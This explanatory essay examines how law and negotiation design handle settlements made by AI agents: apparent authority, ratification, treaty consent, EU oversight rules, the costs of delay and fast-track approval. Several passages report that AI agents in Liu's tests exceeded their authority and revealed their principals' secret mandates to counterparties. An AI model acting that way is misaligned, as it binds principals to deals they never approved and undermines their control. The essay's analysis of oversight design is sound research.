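A firm's approval rule may not protect it if the other side doesn't know about the rule, because the firm's agent may still have ostensible authority, which American lawyers usually call *apparent authority*. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, the other side's belief in the agent's authority must be reasonable and traceable to something the principal said or did. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for federal juries, makes clear that the agent's own assurances are not enough.

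Suppose A writes to B, "Our settlement agent will resolve this claim," and has honoured the settlements the agent accepted in six earlier disputes. In March, A's board decides that it must approve every settlement, but nobody tells B. In April, the agent accepts a $4.3 million settlement. The agent no longer has actual authority to settle, but under the Restatement it keeps apparent authority as long as B reasonably believes it is authorised. A court could therefore hold A to a settlement its board would have refused.

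The size of the deal affects what B can reasonably believe about the agent's authority. Many companies let junior staff settle a $500 refund, but few would settle a $5 million claim without asking someone senior, so B has more reason to check that authority when the claim is large. If A's agent bargains on a marketplace without revealing whom it represents, A still may not rely on private limits that a third party would not have expected.

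It is less certain that these rules apply to software. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* nevertheless applies apparent authority to company chatbots by looking at what the business led its customers to believe. Courts can also hold a company responsible without using agency law. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* describes a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman, who expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

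Article 8 of the Model Law might not protect A in this example. Agents are known to sometimes exceed their authority, as Liu's did, so B could argue that A should have expected it. A can easily avoid this argument by having its agent state in its first message that it has no power to accept, and name the person who does.

The firms should also keep payment credentials away from their agents. Goodwin Procter's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if a bank follows an agreed security procedure in good faith, a commercial payment order generally binds the customer even if the customer never authorised it. If B's agent had the credentials, it could pay the $5 million before the board voted.

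### Approving an unauthorised deal afterwards

In agency law, "ratification" usually means approving an unauthorised act after it has happened. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* defines it as affirming another's prior act, which then takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. Suppose A's agent is authorised to settle for no less than $4.8 million but accepts $4.6 million. A's board can adopt the deal, and a court would generally treat it as binding from the day the agent accepted. If the agent only has power to propose terms, it breaks no rule by bringing back $4.6 million, and there is no contract until the board approves.

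The effect of a false report by A's agent may also depend on the kind of approval the board gives. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". If A's board adopted an unauthorised deal because its agent had misdescribed it, A could argue that the approval was ineffective. If the board instead signed the settlement as the planned last step, B could usually rely on the signature, provided B did not know about the false report. Planned approval may therefore give A less legal protection against its own agent's false reports, which is another reason for the board to read the settlement rather than rely on the agent's description.

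A company can also ratify by its conduct. If A's finance department knowingly keeps a payment that B made under an unauthorised settlement, a court may treat this as approval even though the board never voted.

### Settlements that a client or a court must approve

Lawyers already negotiate under something close to a ratification rule. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decision on whether to settle. The client can give permission in advance, for instance to accept any offer above $4.8 million, and can withdraw it later. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain matters well enough for the client to make an informed decision.

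Despite these duties, some states let the other side enforce a deal that the client never approved. In *Brumbelow v. Northern Propane Gas* (1983), Georgia's supreme court held that opponents may assume a lawyer has full authority to settle unless the client has limited that authority and they have been told. In many other states, hiring a lawyer does not by itself give the lawyer authority to settle. American courts therefore disagree about whether a limit binds an opponent who was not told of it, even in a profession where everyone knows that the client is supposed to decide.

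In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many others, who cannot all take part in the negotiations. Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure therefore requires court approval of any settlement that would bind the class. Members receive notice and may object. The judge decides whether the deal is "fair, reasonable, and adequate" after considering, among other things, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length and whether the terms treat members equitably. The judge can refuse the settlement but cannot rewrite it. The judge would still have to conduct this review if AI agents had negotiated the terms.

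For smaller groups, Model Rule 1.8(g) says that a lawyer who settles for several clients together must tell each client how the others will share in the deal, then get that client's informed consent in a signed document. A similar rule would help the three insurers who share A's claim, since the largest of them might write the agent's instructions to suit itself.

### Who can bind a state?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out how states consent to treaties. The United States has not joined it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries by virtue of their office. Other representatives normally need *full powers*, a document designating them to act for the state.

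Articles 11 to 14 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow states to express consent by signature, by an exchange of documents, by ratification or by other agreed means. A treaty needs ratification only if its text provides for it or the states otherwise show that they intend it. Ratification in this sense is the state's formal act toward the other parties. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents.

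When a treaty does not need ratification, a minister's signature can bind the country at once, even if the minister thought otherwise. In 1990, the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to make a binding agreement. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were binding, based on their text and the circumstances rather than his private intentions.

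A country that has signed a treaty subject to ratification also has a limited duty under article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. This did not require the United States to meet its Kyoto target after signing in 1998, and Bush's rejection of the Protocol in 2001 ended whatever duty it did have. A and B would have to write such a duty themselves. For example, B could promise not to move its cash to its parent company while the boards consider the settlement.

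Article 46 rarely helps a country whose representative ignored its approval rules. The country can escape the agreement only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the breach would have been obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), Nigeria argued that a boundary declaration signed by its head of state in 1975 was not binding because the ruling military council had never approved it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that a limit on a head of state's powers is not obvious unless the country has at least publicised it properly, and that governments have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional law.

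Private instructions have even less effect. Under article 47, a country can rely on a specific limit to its representative's authority only if it told the other negotiating states about the limit before the representative consented. Firm A is in much the same position if it adopts an approval rule without telling B.

### Does treaty law require a human act when commercial law does not?

This claim is roughly right about the final step. The Vienna Convention refers to persons who represent states, and its drafters plainly had officials in mind. But it does not require a legislature to vote or the signing official to have read the text.

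Article 11 also lets states agree on other ways of expressing consent. Two governments could probably sign a treaty accepting in advance any adjustments their AI agents negotiate within set limits. Something similar already happens without AI. Many technical amendments to the main convention on ship safety take effect unless enough governments object by a deadline, so a country can acquire a new obligation without signing anything new.

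Commercial law depends on human decisions more than section 14 suggests. Someone has to deploy the agent, and clients and judges have the final say on many settlements. Commercial law differs from treaty law mostly in when humans consent. A firm can consent to a deal in advance by deploying an agent, whereas under treaty law an official normally consents to the finished text. A ratification rule would therefore change much more for companies than for states.

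### Did anyone really consent?

An agreement can be legally binding and still lack legitimacy, meaning that the people who must live with it have good reason to deny that it was properly made. Supporters of human sign-off can argue that nobody fully consents to terms they have not seen. When A's board sends its agent to negotiate, it cannot know what A will give up until it reads the finished settlement, which might include an apology, a confidentiality clause or a licence for B to keep using the disputed technology.

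Agency law offers some support for this view. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts. The consent must also concern either a specific transaction or a type of transaction the principal could reasonably expect.

A director who signs a forty-page settlement without reading it makes it enforceable, but their consent is no more informed than if they had never received it. Even an attentive reader can miss a poor price, as the participants in Anthropic's marketplace apparently did. The director also needs a real power to refuse. When American railway workers voted down their contract in 2022, Congress imposed the same terms, so it would be odd to say they consented. An employee whose manager expects them to approve every deal has little more choice.

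Human approval of the final text adds less when the principal could foresee the terms. A board that spends an afternoon choosing a minimum price has probably consented to a price of $4.9 million more fully than a manager who approves that figure in ten seconds. Instructions given in advance are a poorer substitute for approval when the agents may invent terms that nobody considered beforehand.

### Who answers for a bad deal?

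Nobody can dismiss an AI agent, sue it or vote it out, but a named signatory can be asked to explain the deal to shareholders or voters, and so has a reason to read it carefully. This accountability is probably the best argument for requiring a signature even when the signatory seldom refuses to sign.

The signature matters less for the firm's own liability, because UNCITRAL's Model Law would attribute the agent's actions to the firm with or without it. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that suppliers typically disclaim responsibility for what their agents do, so the customer often bears the loss. The signature adds an identifiable person inside the firm who made the decision.

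The person who signs a settlement may have had little control over it. Suppose a company's managers buy an AI agent on terms that give them no access to its logs, then ask one lawyer to approve 200 settlements a day. If the lawyer approves a bad one, the file will contain the lawyer's signature but no record of the managers' choices. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

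In a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. He did not study bargaining, but the same concern arises when an overworked lawyer signs a settlement that AI systems negotiated.

A firm can reduce the problem by making the people who control the process share responsibility for it. A could record who chose the agent, who wrote its instructions and how much time the lawyer had for each case. Clifford Chance advises firms to negotiate for rights to audit their agents and obtain explanations of what the agents did. Without such rights, the lawyer and the managers may be unable to explain why the agent accepted a bad offer.

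### People who never sign

Ratification can give a say to people the negotiators overlooked. An AI agent follows the instructions of whoever deployed it, usually a few managers or officials. If a parliament or a union's membership must ratify the settlement, many more people can reject it, as Boeing's machinists did with a proposed contract in 2024.

A rule that requires only one human on each side to ratify a settlement guarantees much less. Suppose A sued B over faulty valves, and their AI agents agree that B will pay A an extra $400,000 to keep the fault secret. Both boards may fully understand this term and approve it, but B's other customers still have the same valves, and neither board represents them.

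Better agents would not necessarily solve this, because an agent that is perfectly loyal to B may be especially good at keeping the fault from B's other customers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have neglected both an agent's loyalty and the third parties who deal with it, although both are central to agency law. B's other customers are even easier to overlook because they do not deal with either agent.

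In a class action, affected people are notified of a proposed settlement and can object to it, and a judge who works for neither side decides whether to approve it. This would be far too slow for a refund, but when a settlement affects thousands of outsiders, a similar hearing would protect them better than extra signatures from the same two companies.

### What do Europe's rules on human oversight cover?

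Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

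These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, article 14 will not create a general ratification rule. An agent that A uses to bargain over a commercial claim would not normally count as high-risk. A system that helps an arbitrator assess the facts and apply the law might, and so might one that makes decisions about employees' working terms. The Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk systems, but it does not generally require them to approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match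 before anyone acts on it. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an agent that negotiated a ceasefire would probably fall outside it.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives individuals a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It does not protect companies such as A and B, but it might help a customer whose claim an insurer's agent settled without any human involvement. A token signature does not count as human involvement under European regulators' guidance, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

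## What does waiting for human approval cost?

If a settlement between two firms binds neither until both boards approve it, the firms remain in dispute while they wait. Circumstances may change before the vote, and one firm may use the time to strengthen its position. Reviewing the settlement also takes up time that people could spend on other work.

### The dispute goes on

Suppose the dispute costs firms A and B $50,000 a month each in legal fees, managers' time and postponed orders. A three-month review then costs them a combined $300,000, or 15% of the $2 million they save by settling. A 20-month review would use up the whole saving.

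Late payment hurts A but costs the two firms nothing overall. If B pays the $5 million three months later, A loses about $75,000 at 6% annual interest. B gains about the same amount by keeping the money, so it has less reason to hurry.

States often wait much longer. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, examined 2,595 investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007, in which pairs of countries promise to protect each other's investors. About half of such treaties take effect within two years. By 2007, 2,030 treaties in the sample were in force, and more than 90% of those had taken effect within five years of signature. One that France and Chad signed in 1960 was still not in force 47 years later. Until both countries ratify, investors cannot use the treaty's arbitration procedure.

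These figures measure the time until a treaty takes effect, and for much of that time probably nobody is reading the text. But *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, a summary by the same researchers for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that ratification is slower where the legislature's approval is harder to win and faster where politics is more predictable.

### Patience and price

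The more impatient side will usually concede more to avoid waiting. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, calculated this effect for two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a sum, as in Humphreys's model but without a ratifier.

Let d₁ be the fraction of a deal's value that A keeps after one round of delay, and d₂ the fraction that B keeps. Call A's share x when A makes the first offer, and B's share y when B does. Each side offers the other just enough that it gains nothing by waiting a round to make its own offer:

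1 − x = d₂y

1 − y = d₁x

Solving these equations gives A's share when it makes the first offer:

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

Suppose a round takes a month, and a month's delay reduces a deal's value by 1% for A and 3% for B. A then gets about 76% of the $2 million saving, and the firms settle at $5.51 million. If B also lost only 1%, they would settle at almost exactly $5 million. The firms agree immediately in both cases, but the prospect of delay still affects the price.

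A fixed review after every agreement reduces the value of any deal by the same proportion, so in this model it doesn't change each side's share. Longer gaps between offers don't change the shares much either. With three months between offers, A gets 76% if it makes the first offer and 74% if B does.

An approval rule shifts the settlement price more if it makes waiting more expensive for one side. Suppose B must stop selling the disputed product until a settlement is approved, and this doubles its loss to 6% a month. With monthly rounds, the settlement rises to $5.73 million. Three months of waiting costs B $150,000, so B might also pay A for a quick vote. This gives A a reason to pretend that its board is slow.

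Rubinstein also considers parties who lose a fixed sum each round. If A makes the first offer and loses $40,000 a round while B loses $50,000, A gets the entire $2 million. If A instead loses $60,000 a round, it gets only $50,000. Few real negotiators would give up so much over a small difference in costs. The result requires unequal costs, so it doesn't apply to firms that each lose $50,000.

### Terms that go out of date

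A longer review makes it more likely that one side will no longer want the agreed terms. Suppose that during the review a court rules on a similar case, and both firms now expect an award of $6.5 million instead of $5 million. A would net $5.5 million from a trial, so its board refuses the $5 million settlement. Any settlement between $5.5 million and $7.5 million would still leave both firms better off, but the agents have to bargain again and may not have time if the trial is about to start.

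Settlements that divide the gains evenly are more likely to survive changes in the expected award during review. Both boards will still approve $5 million as long as the expected award stays between $4 million and $6 million. A settlement of $5.8 million leaves B only $0.2 million better off than a trial would, so B's board will refuse it if the expected award falls below $4.8 million. Suppose the expected award starts at $5 million and rises or falls by $250,000 each month with equal probability. After three months, B would refuse the $5.8 million settlement half the time, but neither board would refuse $5 million. If A expects a long review, it should leave B a reasonable share of the gains.

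Ye (2016) argues in *Bilateral Investment Treaties* that governments also revise their estimates of an investment treaty's costs after signing it, as they see investors bring claims under such treaties.

### Using the wait

One side may profit from the delay. Suppose a settlement between companies A and B requires B to stop selling a product that earns it $200,000 a month, but B can keep selling until both boards have voted. A three-month review costs B $150,000, but B earns $600,000 from the product in that time. B's managers then have a good reason to prolong the review by asking for documents they don't need. B could also use the time to redesign the product to work without A's technology, then reject the settlement and offer less.

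Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, extend Rubinstein's model by letting the parties take actions that affect their payoffs before they agree. If both parties are patient enough, they may delay agreement at a cost to themselves, even with full rationality and complete information. How long they delay depends on the payoffs available in the meantime. Busch and Wen model bargaining rather than review, but a provisional settlement leaves A and B in a similar position, because neither has to change its behaviour yet.

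### 2,000 settlements a day

A large company may have thousands of small disputes. If its agents settle 2,000 a day and a person spends six minutes reviewing each settlement, the reviews take 200 hours a day, which is the work of 25 people on eight-hour shifts. At $60 an hour, each review costs $6. If the other side also needs a person's approval and takes as long, the two sides together need 50 people and spend $12 per settlement. That is trivial for a $5 million claim but is 30% of a $40 refund.

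Too few reviewers also cause delay. If the company employs 20 instead of 25, they review 1,600 settlements a day and leave 400 undone. After 20 working days, the backlog is 8,000 settlements, or five days' work. The reviewers could keep up by cutting each review to 4.8 minutes, but this would add to the fatigue that leads people to approve requests unread.

Some small settlements would no longer be worth making if humans had to approve them. In a model by the economist Cramton, bargaining costs money and only the buyer knows what the goods are worth to it. The parties may trade immediately, trade after a delay or give up at once, depending on the possible gains and the costs of bargaining. Approval costs could also lead parties to give up. If settling a complaint would save the two sides $10 in total but the reviews cost $12, they would be better off dropping the complaint.

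Walmart's talks with suppliers show how many negotiations a company can automate. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that the company has more than 100,000 suppliers, and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiating. Hiring enough buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than Walmart gained, so it used a chatbot from Pactum. Pactum says it helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*.

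But even 2,000 simultaneous negotiations may produce only a modest number of agreements each day. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that in a Canadian pilot, Walmart reached agreement with 64% of participating suppliers, after 11 days on average. At those rates, 2,000 negotiations would produce about 116 agreements a day, which two people could review if they spent six minutes on each agreement.

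In these talks, Walmart's staff make their decisions before the bargaining starts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes how buyers and business managers choose the suppliers and the acceptable trade-offs, such as a discount for earlier payment. Then "the buyer steps out of the process" and the chatbot negotiates with a person at the supplier, who can still refuse. According to the article, these tools produce predictable results, which makes it safer for buyers to step out. Companies have less reason to trust language-model agents this way, because the ones Liu tested sometimes exceeded their authority.

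Companies also require human approval for some purchases but not others. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk. Walmart's AI negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Shoppers will soon be able to give an AI agent a spending limit or require it to get approval for every transaction, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

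If a supplier takes 11 days to agree to a deal, one more day for human review adds only about 9% to the time. Two AI agents might agree in minutes, so the review would take up nearly all the time before their deal took effect. The number of deals could also grow much faster than the number of reviewers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by just 278 people. If every negotiation had produced a settlement, one person spending six minutes on each would have needed about nine years of full-time work to review them all.

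### What a pause can achieve

Delay gives people time to find mistakes. Suppose someone tricks A's agent into accepting $3 million, which is $1 million less than A would get from a trial. The table shows how likely a review must be to catch such a settlement for A to gain from the review on average.

| Length of review | Cost to A | Chance of catching the bad settlement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
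| One week | about $11,500 | 1.2% |
| One month | $50,000 | 5% |
| Three months | $150,000 | 15% |

The first week is probably the most useful, because a careful reader will soon notice a wrong figure. Extra months help only if the firm has something slower to check, such as B's finances.

When A refuses a bad price, it avoids a $1 million loss but B misses out on a $1 million gain, so the two firms together are no richer. Human review can also find problems that both firms benefit from fixing. If A's engineers find that B cannot make the promised replacement parts by the agreed date, changing the date may prevent a second lawsuit.

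Consulting the people affected can also make an agreement more durable. Haftel and Thompson argue that ratification grounds a treaty in domestic institutions and strengthens the groups that support it, so other governments have more reason to trust the commitment. They also cite research finding that investment treaties in force affect investment more than those only signed. But these benefits come from approval rather than from waiting, and some consultation can happen earlier. Most EU governments consulted widely at home while negotiating the Amsterdam Treaty, to avoid trouble at ratification.

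A delay can also save a country from a treaty it would regret. Brazil signed fourteen investment treaties in the 1990s and had ratified none of them when Haftel and Thompson wrote. Foreign investors therefore could not use those treaties to bring claims against Brazil, though Brazilian investors abroad also lacked their protection.

Anger may fade too. A's directors might be so angry with B that they would go to trial rather than accept $5 million. A month's pause costs the two firms $100,000, while a trial would waste $2 million, so the pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a settlement by more than five percentage points. It is unclear whether it would, because directors might calm down or grow angrier as the legal bills arrive.

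### Disputes between states

States can probably tolerate a long review of a settlement if existing arrangements are acceptable and neither side can gain much by waiting. This is often true of trade agreements. Congress took years to approve the agreements that the United States signed with Panama, Colombia and South Korea. They had no legal effect in the meantime, but trade continued under the old rules.

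Waiting does much more harm during a war. If fighting kills 100 people a day and a parliament takes 30 days to approve a settlement, 3,000 people die in the meantime. A ceasefire can prevent most of those deaths, as Colombia's did after the 2016 referendum, but only if it starts before the parliament votes.

Even a ceasefire may not help if one army is getting stronger. Suppose two states, North and South, dispute territory worth 100 points to each, and each would lose 10 points by fighting a war. If they are equally likely to win, each expects 40 points from war, so both prefer an even division at 50 each. But if ratification takes thirty days, and reinforcements will raise North's chance of winning to 70% in that time, North will then expect 60 points from war and South only 20. North's legislature would therefore refuse 50. If the two states split the remaining 20 points evenly, South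 would get 30 in total. South does better to attack today, when it expects 40, even though both sides would have gained from a settlement that took effect at once.

A short human review might still be possible in a crisis. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the most dangerous phase of the Cuban missile crisis by exchanging messages over a few days. Each leader approved his own side's commitments, and the US Senate did not vote on them. The same might work with AI negotiators, though this is conjecture. They could draft terms faster than diplomats can, but leaders would need just as long to read them, and a leader who had not followed the bargaining might need longer.

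## Which forms of approval reduce delay and failed deals?

Ratifiers refuse fewer finished settlements when they state their limits before the talks or answer questions during them, and a deadline for their vote shortens the wait. But each of these designs loses some benefit of requiring a vote on every finished settlement. The table compares six designs with that requirement.

| Design | Leverage | Legitimacy | Delay | Risk of a late refusal |
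|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance mandate | Little if secret, more if public and firm | Good if the ratifier could foresee the terms | None within the limits | None within the limits |
| Approval above a threshold | Only in large deals | Weaker for small deals | Only in large deals | Only in large deals |
| Veto window | Little if the other side expects silence | Weak if nobody read the notice | Fixed and usually short | Lower |
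| Consultation during the talks | Less, because the ratifier is easy to reach | Good if the ratifier can still change the terms | Mostly before the agents agree | Lower |
| Yes-or-no vote by a deadline | Preserves the threat of a veto | Good if the voters had an early say | Limited | Lower, because nobody can add conditions |
| Provisional performance | Favours whoever benefits early | Weak if the steps are hard to undo | Little before the deal starts to work | Still present, and a refusal costs more |

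### Limits set in advance

In 1934, Congress gave the president an advance mandate to cut tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy*. The president could agree to cuts with other countries within ranges Congress had set, then put them into effect by proclamation. The authority always had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it 11 times until 1962.

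Suppose A's board secretly authorises its agent to accept $4.8 million or more. If B offers $4.9 million, the agent can close the deal at once. But the agent can't credibly warn B of a board veto, because the board won't vote on the deal and B can't check any limit the agent claims to have.

If A publishes the mandate, B knows what to offer. In the earlier example with one final offer, B knew only that A's minimum was between $4 million and $6 million, so it offered $5 million.

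| A's mandate | If secret | If published |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8 million or more | Settlement at $5 million | Settlement at $4.8 million |
| $5.2 million or more | Trial, worth $4 million to A | Settlement at $5.2 million |

A loses $200,000 by publishing in the first case and gains $1.2 million in the second. A board with a low minimum therefore has a reason to publish a higher one. But if both boards publish mandates, there may be no price acceptable to both, as with two strict ratifiers.

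Agents may also reveal a secret mandate. In up to 20% of episodes in Liu's tests, depending on the model, agents told the other side the level at which they could accept without asking, and the scripted counterparty exploited it. Mandates can go out of date too. When the principal raised its minimum partway through, 13% of the agreements that followed met the old minimum but not the new one.

Software outside the model can check each acceptance against the current limit. Liu tried this on one model, and the check removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. But it did not significantly increase the share of negotiations that ended correctly without a serious breach of duty. This was because the software did not read the agent's messages and so could not stop leaks.

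### Approval only for large or irreversible deals

A threshold limits human review to the deals that need it most. If 5% of the 2,000 daily settlements in the earlier example exceed $1,000, reviewing only those takes 10 hours instead of 200. In 1984, Congress set a threshold for trade agreements by requiring its approval for tariff changes beyond a certain size.

Price alone is a poor guide to which deals need approval. A company can often recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a trade secret to a competitor. A better rule would also require human approval for any deal that discloses secrets, gives up a legal claim or lasts for years. Goodwin Procter recommends a similar pause for payments to unusual merchants, in atypical amounts or through new payment channels.

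A threshold also affects the terms of deals close to it. Suppose A's agent can settle claims for less than $10,000 without approval. B might offer $9,999 for a claim worth $10,400, and A might reasonably accept to avoid a review. But an agent that optimized only for closing quickly might accept the same offer for a claim worth $14,000.

### When silence means approval

A veto window starts when each ratifier receives notice of the deal, and the deal takes effect unless a ratifier objects before the window closes. The wait is predictable and an absent manager cannot prolong it, but a bad deal can take effect without that manager's review.

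Of the earlier 1,000 settlements, 900 are worth $1 million more to A than a trial and 100 are worth $1 million less. If a manager opens 30% of the notices in time and judges those settlements correctly, the default outcome applies to the other 70%.

- If silence means refusal, 270 good settlements and no bad ones take effect, so A gains $270 million.
- If silence means approval, all 900 good settlements and 70 bad ones take effect, so A gains $830 million.

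The veto window does worse only if A loses more than nine times as much from each bad settlement as it gains from a good one. It therefore suits routine deals with limited losses, but not deals that could ruin the company.

Congress considered a veto window for trade agreements and rejected it. Under the House's version of the Trade Act of 1974, an agreement that changed American law would have taken effect unless either chamber voted it down within 90 days. The Senate's version instead required both chambers to pass a law, according to the House Ways and Means Committee and Senate Finance Committee's *Summary of Senate Amendments to H.R. 10710, Trade Act of 1974* (1974).

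Congress later used a veto window to decide whether the president's special trade procedure should continue. In May 1991, opponents forced votes on stopping it but lost by 192 to 231 in the House and 36 to 59 in the Senate (Smith 2001, *Fast-Track Negotiating Authority for Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*). Hundreds of legislators, many with staff, were watching for that deadline, but a company's claims manager might not be watching for a similar one.

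Zhu and colleagues suggest a "draft-and-hold" queue for AI negotiators. It would show the user each proposed trade and the reasons for it, then release the trade unless the user objects. They have not tested the queue, and they warn that users who feel they must check everything would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

### Asking the ratifier during the talks

An agent can also show its ratifier the terms before accepting them. If A's board dislikes a draft at $4.9 million, the agent can keep bargaining, and B has not yet relied on a deal. Consultation takes time, but it moves much of the argument to a stage when the terms can still change. It also weakens any claim that the board can't reconsider its limit because it is too hard to reach.

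Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. This finding comes from general agent work, so it does not show whether an agent would check in about the right terms in a negotiation.

Since 1974, Congress has required the president to notify it 90 days before signing a trade agreement and to consult its committees during the talks. The committees usually hold "mock markups", informal sessions in which they propose changes to a draft of the law that would carry out the agreement. The administration can then see what members object to before it submits the formal bill.

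But consultation can become a formality. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that trade officials met extensively with members of Congress and staff from 2002 to 2007. Many staff complained that the meetings were briefings rather than discussions, left too little time to influence the talks, and did not always cover last-minute changes to the text. A board could have the same complaint if its agent sent it a long draft an hour before accepting the deal.

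### Fast track: a yes-or-no vote by a deadline

The Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, used both a mandate and later approval. Congress had authorised tariff cuts in 1962, so the president could make them without another vote. American negotiators also agreed to abolish the American Selling Price and change the rules on dumping, the sale of exports at unfairly low prices. These promises required changes to American law that the mandate did not cover.

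According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed a resolution in 1966 telling the Johnson administration not to negotiate such commitments. The administration ignored it, and Congress declined to make the changes. Clinton's negotiators later went ahead in much the same way despite the Byrd–Hagel resolution.

The president's negotiating authority expired in 1967, and Congress did not renew it for seven years. Other governments were reluctant to bargain without an assurance that Congress would vote within a definite time. The Trade Act of 1974 answered them with a procedure that became known as *fast track*:

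1. The president consults Congress during the talks and gives notice before signing.
2. After signing, the president sends both chambers a bill to carry out the agreement.
3. Committees have 45 days of session to consider the bill, after which it moves on automatically.
4. Each chamber votes within another 15 days of session, after at most 20 hours of debate. Nobody can amend the bill, and a simple majority passes it.

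The Tokyo Round, which ran from 1973 to 1979, was the first test. Its agreements, on subjects such as government purchasing, product standards and dumping, again required changes to American law. President Carter (1979) sent them to Congress in *Multilateral Trade Negotiations Message to the Congress Transmitting Trade Agreements*, dated 19 June. The House approved them by 395 votes to 7 on 11 July, and the Senate by 90 to 4 on 23 July, 34 days after Carter sent them.

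The contrast with the Kennedy Round suggests that the new procedure helped, but does not show which part mattered. Members had been able to influence the agreements during the talks, and with majorities that large, the bill might well have survived ordinary debate.

Congress has approved 17 major trade agreements since 1979, all but one under fast track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024). The exception, an agreement with Jordan, passed both chambers by voice vote. But this record is selective because, as with treaties, presidents can avoid likely defeats by not asking for a vote. For example, the United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with 11 other countries in February 2016, but Congress never voted on it.

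Needing only a simple majority probably made a difference in some cases. NAFTA, the agreement with Canada and Mexico, passed the Senate by 61 to 38. The agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic passed by 55 to 45, and the one with Oman by 62 to 32. None reached the two thirds that a treaty needs. However, this advantage comes from approving trade agreements as ordinary laws, which Congress can do without fast track.

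Either chamber of Congress can suspend fast track's timetable, because each can change its own rules. In April 2008, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable for an agreement with Colombia. Congress approved the agreement in October 2011, almost five years after the two governments signed it.

The ban on amendments did not stop Congress from demanding changes either. In 2007, congressional leaders and the Bush administration agreed to new terms on labour, the environment and intellectual property for agreements that the administration had already negotiated with Colombia, Peru, Panama and South Korea.

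A board that ratifies a settlement already votes yes or no on a fixed text. Fast track would add a deadline and a promise not to attach conditions like those Lodge attached to the Treaty of Versailles. For example, A and B could agree that both boards will vote within ten working days. But either board could still refuse in the hope of a better offer.

### Did fast track weaken Congress?

Public Citizen's *Fast Track* objects that fast-track authority lets the executive choose the partner countries, decide the contents and sign the agreement before Congress votes. In *More Information on Fast Track Trade Authority*, the group adds that more than 500 official corporate advisers have access to texts that are often secret even from Congress. The Scholars Strategy Network argues that legislators can't stay out of the talks now that trade agreements affect matters such as food safety and labour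 rights.

*Trade and the Separation of Powers* disputes the claim, often made by supporters, that fast track protects the national interest from local lobbying. The paper argues that Congress's parochial interests bring strong, undervalued benefits to trade policy. A senator who defends one town's factory may notice a harm that the president's negotiators missed.

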